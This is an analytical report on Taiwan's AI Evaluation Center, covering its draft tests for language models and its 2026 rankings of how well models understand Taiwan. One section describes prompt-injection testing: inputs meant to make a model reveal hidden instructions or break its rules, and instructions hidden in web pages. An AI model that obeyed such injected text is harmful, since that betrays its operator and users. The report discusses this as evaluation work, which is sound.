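In the consistency test, the model writes a text from one word and then has to extract the keyword from that text. This checks whether its writing and summarising agree, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by reliability. However, a model that misunderstands the word can write about the wrong thing and still pass by naming the word as the keyword.

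The typing-error test fits the definition best. The tester puts a word into a short sentence, swaps in a wrong character or changes the order of the characters, and asks the model for a translation. For example, 颱風 might become 台風, which ordinarily means stage presence. If the sentence is about a storm that closed the schools, a reliable model should still translate the word as "typhoon".

The tester should also submit the correct sentence, which the draft doesn't require. Otherwise the model might fail only because it can't interpret the word even when it's written correctly. The tester must also choose the errors carefully, because reversing the characters in 颱風 (typhoon) produces 風颱, the Taiwanese Hokkien word for typhoon.

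### Security: prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's input to make it disobey its operator. The laboratory tries two kinds. It first enters text designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions and checks whether the answer contains them. It then enters text designed to get around the model's rules and checks whether the model breaks them.

Both are real weaknesses of language models, and the test fits its criterion better than the accuracy test fits its own. But it covers only a small part of security. The draft's definition includes unauthorised access and the integrity of data, and a tester cannot fully assess either by typing into a chat window. The draft also does not mention instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf.

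A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time, since developers can train a model to resist the known ones while attackers invent others. A language model on its own has no operator's instructions to leak, so the laboratory would have to write some to test for leaks. The result would then depend partly on how well the laboratory wrote them.

### Privacy: numbers in the right format

The laboratory prepares questions about four kinds of data: national identity numbers, landline numbers, mobile numbers and credit card numbers. It asks the model these questions and checks, automatically or with human help, whether the answers contain text in the format of any of these numbers.

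A match doesn't show that the model has disclosed anything. A Taiwanese identity number is a letter followed by nine digits, and a model can easily make one up. A matching telephone number may be a bank's public hotline. To establish a leak, someone would have to show that the number belongs to a real person and that the model was not supposed to reveal it.

The test can also miss serious leaks. The draft counts a person's state of health as private, but a sentence such as "Mrs Chen from the third floor has cancer" has no distinctive format for the test to detect. The automatic test is a low-effort first filter, and the human check matters more.

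### Fairness: changing one attribute

To test fairness, the laboratory writes questions that mention a personal attribute, changes the attribute and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The administration lists 16 attributes: race, skin colour, age, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, nationality, place of residence, religion, politics, occupation, marriage, pregnancy, breastfeeding, physical or mental disability, and family care.

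Suppose the tester asks, "A man of 32 with six years' experience in accounting has applied to be a team leader. Should we interview him?" The tester then asks the same question about a woman. If the model recommends an interview for the man but not for the woman, it fails. If it recommends both but suggests asking the woman about her plans for children, the result depends on how the laboratory defines "the same answer", because the draft doesn't specify whether the wording, the meaning or only the final recommendation has to match.

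This is a sensible way to find unequal treatment, and it needs no agreed correct answer. But it misses any bias that appears in every answer. If a father and a mother each ask who should give up work to look after a baby, and the model's answer to both is the mother, the model passes because the answers match.

The test can also penalise correct answers. For example, someone who asks whether a medicine is safe should get a different answer if she is pregnant. The laboratory therefore has to leave out questions where the attribute should affect the answer, which takes human judgement.

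Chance can also cause false alarms. If a model recommends an interview 90% of the time, for men and women alike, two separate answers will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, although the model has no bias. A laboratory can deal with this by asking each version of the question many times and comparing the rates, but the draft contains no such instruction.

According to 林 and 鍾, a ministry official told British researchers in March 2024 that AIEC also used Taiwanese vocabulary and cultural references to test both accuracy and fairness. A model that knows little about Taiwan might serve Taiwanese users worse than others, and swapping attributes would not reveal this kind of unfairness.

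### No published pass mark

The draft doesn't specify a pass mark for any of the tests, or how many questions to ask. Both affect which models pass. A model that chooses the right word 90% of the time would usually score between about 82% and 98% on a test of 50 questions, and between 88% and 92% on a test of 1,000. With a pass mark of 85%, the shorter test would sometimes fail such a model by chance.

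The Ministry of Digital Affairs' later performance reports, for 2024 and 2025 (the latter titled *114年度施政績效報告*), also give no pass mark or sample size in their passages on AIEC. AIEC may well have set both without publishing them.

### Testing since 2024

In 2024, AIEC developed its methods, question bank and tools for testing language models. It followed the procedure used to build question banks for Taiwan's national education tests, took expert advice, and calibrated its own tests on openly available models. It then offered testing and guidance to developers.

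The ministry told parliament that by October 2025 AIEC had worked with companies including the chip designer MediaTek, the cloud company 台智雲, the Hon Hai Research Institute and Chang Chun Petrochemical, and had given them feedback on each indicator. A petrochemical company doesn't obviously belong to any of the draft's five industries, so AIEC seems not to keep strictly to the scope set out in the guidelines.

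The ministry counted 19 completed cases of company testing in 2025, but companies had submitted 90 products and models by the end of that year. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the submissions came before 2025 or one case can include several models.

No ministry document found so far describes the submission procedure in detail. The only full account is Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), an unsigned article that has to be read with caution. It dates results for GPT-5 to 2024, before OpenAI released that model, and wrongly makes evaluation compulsory for high-risk systems. It describes four stages:

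1. The company applies, submits technical documents and receives a preliminary risk class.
2. It connects the model through an API, or installs it offline if the data are sensitive.
3. It can take a free practice test with about 1,725 public questions.
4. The laboratory runs the formal test with confidential questions, and a verification body reviews the report before issuing a certificate.

Meishi Journal names the Industrial Technology Research Institute's measurement centre as the first approved laboratory and the National Institute of Cyber Security as the verification body. This is plausible, since both institutes worked on the 2024 draft and Tang had already described a confidential question set. If it is correct, the two institutes that worked on the draft also test the models and check the results. The roles are formally separate, but a company might reasonably want a laboratory that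 had no part in designing the scheme.

AIEC's closest foreign partner is LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. The two signed a memorandum of understanding on 16 October 2024, and AIEC has since shared its experience of building a question bank for a local language. The ministry also plans to try out UL 3115, a verification scheme for AI, in Taiwan with the American testing company UL Solutions.

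Progress beyond language models is less clear. In 2024, Tang offered companies tests of image classification and planned to add object detection in 2025, followed by audio, generated video and multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input or output. Lin also described such tests as under development. The ministry's performance reports for 2024 and 2025 don't record any finished test of these kinds, and Meishi Journal still listed voice and video as future work in March 2026. More recently, Taiwan News reported that the digital minister had promised evaluations of specialised models for industry, and that law and finance are among the fields where Taiwan is promoting its own AI.

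### What ACE-1-24B passed

On 15 October 2025 the Taiwanese company APMIC announced that its Traditional Chinese language model, ACE-1-24B, was one of the first such models to pass AIEC's trustworthiness test. Mashdigi's report, *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*, relies on the company's announcement and contains no scores, list of tests or pass mark.

The word "passed" suggests that AIEC had a threshold by then. Without knowing the threshold, a customer can't tell whether ACE-1-24B passed easily or barely, or how it compares with a model that never took the test.

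It is also unclear which criteria the result covers. APMIC described AIEC's framework as including security, fairness and explainability, but the 2024 draft has no test for explainability. AIEC may have added one since, or APMIC may have been describing the list of all ten criteria. APMIC also promoted the model's ability to write out its reasoning as an aid to explainability, although the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

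APMIC's chief executive, Wu Bohan, presented the result as a step towards models that are "controllable and adaptable". The company also recommended ACE-1-24B to banks and government agencies because they can run it on their own machines and keep their data in Taiwan. That may be a good reason to buy it, but none of the five known tests measures where the data go or how well an operator can control the model.

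The October 2025 result is separate from AIEC's language model ranking, published on 6 May 2026, which also included APMIC's ACE-1, according to Wang in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5*.

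## Testing whether a model understands Taiwan

Since May 2026, AIEC has published rankings of language models by how well they understand Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs calls this the Taiwan sovereign AI evaluation. Sovereign AI loosely means AI that a country controls itself, and the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, uses the term in two senses. One concerns viewpoint, because a model usually reflects the viewpoint of the country that trained it. The other concerns law, because a model is subject to the law of the country where its servers are. The rankings only cover viewpoint.

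### Exam questions for language and society

The evaluation has three parts: language, society and culture, and values. AIEC tests the first two with questions from the last five years of Taiwan's university entrance exam, according to 邱 (2026), *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*, which carries the ministry's press release. The Chinese paper tests language, and the social studies paper tests understanding of society.

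These questions have official answers, and Taiwanese examiners wrote them for Taiwanese teenagers. The social studies paper covers history, geography and civics, so a model that confuses Taiwan's courts with China's should lose marks.

The Chinese paper is a weaker test of language specific to Taiwan. Part of it covers classical texts, which pupils in China also study, and multiple-choice answers don't show which words a model would use in its own writing. A model could do well and still write 土豆 for potato, the kind of mistake that the 2024 vocabulary test catches. The paper also doesn't test Taiwanese Hokkien, Hakka or the Indigenous languages. AIEC and its French partner LNE have studied how well models understand dialects and proverbs. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said in April 2026 that the two would publish the results together, but it didn't connect that work to the ranking.

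### How the values questions work

The minister told reporters that the questions on "Taiwan values" must have answers that Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree on but China does not. The minister gave the example of the media, which are a fourth estate that keeps watch on the government in Taiwan but the government's mouthpiece in China, according to 吳 (2026) in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster.

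The minister didn't give the wording of the question. Suppose it is whether a newspaper should investigate the failure of a government policy or help the government explain the policy. Taiwan's parties argue about which newspapers are biased, but in principle they would all choose investigation. The Chinese government would prefer that the newspaper help explain the policy. The question therefore qualifies, and a model gets the mark if it chooses investigation.

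The two conditions exclude many topics. Nuclear power and how close Taiwan should be to China both fail the first condition because Taiwan's parties disagree about them. Universal health insurance probably fails the second, even though people in Taiwan value it, because China has no objection to it. The remaining topics mostly concern the difference between a democracy and a one-party state. An American or French model could answer the media question correctly without knowing anything about Taiwan, so the measure separates Taiwan from China much better than it separates Taiwan from other democracies.

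What the test measures also depends on whether AIEC asks about Taiwan's views or the model's own. The ministry's release describes a test of how well models *understand* Taiwan values, whereas Taiwan News described the criterion in July as *alignment* with them. If the question is "What do people in Taiwan expect of the media?", a Chinese model with enough knowledge of Taiwan can answer correctly and still describe the media as a mouthpiece when a prompt doesn't mention Taiwan. A model asked "What should the media do?" might lose the mark for setting out both views without choosing one.

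### The rounds so far

AIEC probably introduced the values questions by the end of 2025. The 2024 draft has none, but according to the ministry's April 2026 report, AIEC tested 77 open-source models on both entrance exam questions and questions on Taiwan values.

AIEC published a ranking on 6 May 2026. According to Wang, APMIC, the Taiwanese company whose model had passed AIEC's trustworthiness test the previous autumn, announced that its ACE-1 was in the global top five overall and first on Taiwan values. 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026) reports that the minister said in a speech on 29 July that AIEC had evaluated 163 models so far on the three measures. AIEC apparently did not publish a new ranking with this total.

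The latest known round came out on 2 September and covered 188 models from places including the United States, China, Taiwan and Europe.

| Place | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (United States) |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (United States) |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (United States) |
| 4 | A model with 30 billion parameters | Yating (雅婷智慧, Taiwan) |

Models from APMIC and the Hon Hai Research Institute were also in the top 20, as 吳 reported.

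Yating's result is impressive for the model's size. The minister said that each of the top three models has more than a trillion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, although their makers don't publish parameter counts. At two bytes per parameter, Yating's model takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single large data-centre chip, while a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 gigabytes. A Taiwanese bank could therefore run a model like Yating's on its own premises, under Taiwanese law. This makes it sovereign AI in the minister's second sense as well as the first, whereas the three models above it are sovereign in neither sense.

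Google ranks third with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is odd because that model dates from 2025 and Google had released newer ones by September 2026. Either AIEC had not tested the newer models or they did worse, and anyone using the ranking to choose a model would want to know which.

### Missing scores and weights

Neither the ministry's release nor the news reports on the September round give scores, the number of questions or the weight of each part, so it is unclear how far Yating was behind Google.

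The weights can change the order. Take two imaginary models:

| | Language | Society | Values | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 45%, 45% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 87.25 |
| Model B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Model B wins easily if the three parts count equally, but Model A wins if values make up only a tenth of the score. Model A could be a model from China with excellent Chinese and the wrong view of the press, the case the ministry most wants to detect. The September round included models from China, but the ministry's release doesn't include their rankings.

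Chance also affects the order, as it does in the 2024 tests. An exam paper has a few dozen questions, so five years of papers in two subjects might yield 500. With 188 models in the ranking, models next to each other could easily swap places by chance.

### A second evaluation beside the ten criteria

The ranking and the ten criteria seem to run side by side. The ministry has not announced that the ranking replaces the criteria, which were still on AIEC's website in September 2026, and its press conference that month was titled "Sovereign AI evaluation × trustworthy AI action". APMIC has a result from each, and the two results cover different things. Security and fairness, for example, are part of the trustworthiness test but not the ranking.

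### The ministry's case

The minister argues that a model can answer in traditional Chinese and still apply another country's political narrative, legal system or social context. For example, a tenant in Taichung who asks how large a deposit a landlord can demand might get the rule for Shanghai in perfect traditional characters, and would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

Training data is a plausible cause. Most of the Chinese text used to train ChatGPT and other leading models comes from simplified Chinese web pages in China, according to TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese news site summarising a Nikkei Asia article. In October 2023, a Taiwanese research institution withdrew a model it had optimised for traditional Chinese, apparently because of disputed output. The Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, opened an investigation and treated the incident as a sign that Taiwan lacked training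 text in traditional Chinese.

This is a good reason to test models on Taiwan's law and society. The minister's broader claim, that a model usually has the ideology of the country that trained it, is harder to apply. mashdigi's *The Department of Data Science and Technology has launched the beta version* notes that many traditional Chinese models are versions of Llama or GPT with extra training. These models therefore have two countries of origin. Three American models are also at the top of a Taiwanese ranking, which suggests that origin is not what matters most, unless American and Taiwanese views coincide on most of the questions.

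### Objections to the ranking

Models may have seen the exam questions before, and a model that had memorised the answers would seem to understand Taiwan even if it didn't. Taiwan publishes its entrance exam papers and answers, and volunteers and companies copy them. The dataset *taiwan exams* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, contains exam questions with the answer options already separated, and a developer can load them directly into a training program. The questions at the top of the file are on biology, but anyone could prepare the Chinese and social studies papers in the same way.

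It is hard to tell whom this favours. Very large models memorise more, which would help the American companies, but Taiwanese developers have more reason to train on Taiwanese exams. AIEC could check for memorisation by comparing each model's score on the newest exam with its scores on older ones. A model that does much worse on an exam held after its training ended has probably memorised some of the older ones.

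iKala, a Taiwanese AI company, has a rival test called TMMLU+, with 22,690 questions in 66 subjects. In iKala's *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* (2026), a sponsored article whose title asks who decides whether an AI is Taiwanese enough, its co-founder 程世嘉 argues that industry and academia should share an open standard and help to improve it. The article doesn't criticise AIEC, and iKala has a product to promote. But anyone can inspect the questions in TMMLU+ and dispute the answers, which would be especially useful for AIEC's values questions, where no exam board has settled what is correct. The drawback is that open questions leak into training data even faster. AIEC could publish a sample and keep the rest secret, as it planned to do with the vocabulary test.

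程世嘉 also warns that companies spend millions on trials before they discover that a model with high public scores can't do their actual work. A model with a high score on school exams can also fail at that work.

Another objection is that agreeing with a national consensus doesn't make a model safe or reliable. A model can correctly describe the press as a watchdog and then invent a court ruling or reveal a customer's phone number. The minister said in July that the evaluations help people understand the capabilities and risks of different models, but the three parts contain no test of security or privacy. Taiwan examines those risks separately. When a legislator asked in November 2025 about the cybersecurity of Chinese-made models, a ministry official named Hou said that the National Security Bureau had investigated them under the ministry's framework and that AIEC had also run tests, according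 to Taipei Times (2025).

The ministry also has a stake in the results. It promotes Taiwanese AI companies and plans to invest up to NT$10 billion in AI start-ups and other digital firms over ten years. It lends companies computing power from a pool of 40 advanced chips, which it wants to expand to 140 in 2026. It hopes the companies will export their models, and it oversees the centre that ranks them. At the September press conference, executives from Yating, APMIC and the Hon Hai Research Institute spoke about their experience of the tests.

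The overall ranking shows no obvious favouritism toward local companies, since American companies took the top three places. AIEC also had little opportunity to favour local companies through the exam questions, because it didn't write them. The values questions allow more opportunity for favouritism, and a Taiwanese model came first on them in May. That model may have done well because a company in Taiwan trained it on Taiwanese text, but outsiders can't check without seeing the questions.

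### The training corpus

The ministry also supplies text for training models. The Control Yuan's investigators, who finished questioning officials in December 2024, accused the ministry of being slow to deal with the shortage of such text. The team behind TAIDE, the government-backed model, had to gather its own material and obtained only 58 public-sector datasets. Only two of these were available in full on the government's open-data platform.

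A year later, on 24 December 2025, the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a collection of AI training texts from more than 200 government agencies to developers, according to its announcement *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* The collection contains policy plans, official reports, research and government publications. Developers may copy and edit the texts for training. According to mashdigi, they must name the source, label their models' output as AI-generated and ensure it isn't substantially similar to the originals.

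The first release had 600 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the corpus has since grown to more than 1.2 billion. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, has contributed over 6.2 million tokens of material, including research and popular science, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Partners with Academia Sinica to Release High-Quality Research Corpora*. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the corpus would be a tiny part of the training data and is probably more useful for adapting an existing model to Taiwan. Government documents are also a fairly narrow source, and a model can learn more from them about how an agency describes a policy than about how people complain about it.

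AIEC has applied to use the corpus. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government Supports AI Through Open Data* lists it among the applicants, alongside TAIDE, Google and the Taiwanese developer Twinkle AI, but gives no purpose. The ministry calls the applicants model developers, although AIEC is a test centre. AIEC may want material for new questions. This could give an advantage to any company that had trained on the same documents, and AIEC would need to keep the passages it used out of the public corpus. It may instead want to check whether its existing questions overlap with the corpus, which would make the ranking more trustworthy.

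### Planned tests for law, finance, education and medicine

The ministry wants to extend the evaluation to specialised models, which Taiwanese companies are already building for law, finance, education and medicine. 邱 reports that 林俊秀, head of the Administration for Digital Industries, said in September that other ministries would supply the rules and professional knowledge of their fields as a basis for the tests. Officials from the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and the Financial Supervisory Commission attended the press conference. The release doesn't list anyone from the health ministry, although medicine is one of the four fields. It also gives no dates, sample questions or pass marks.

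These tests could be more useful than the general ranking. A hospital that wants a model to explain what national health insurance covers can check its answers against the actual rules, and a wrong answer has obvious consequences. In discussing their products, companies at the press conference similarly argued that Taiwanese developers can compete on local knowledge and industry experience without matching the international models at everything.

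Specialised questions take more work to maintain, because a correct answer about tax or drug coverage can become wrong when the rules change. In September, iKala had to update the questions on law, society and government policy in TMMLU+ for this reason. The ministries that write the rules are well placed to tell AIEC about changes, if they keep supplying material after the first set of questions is finished.
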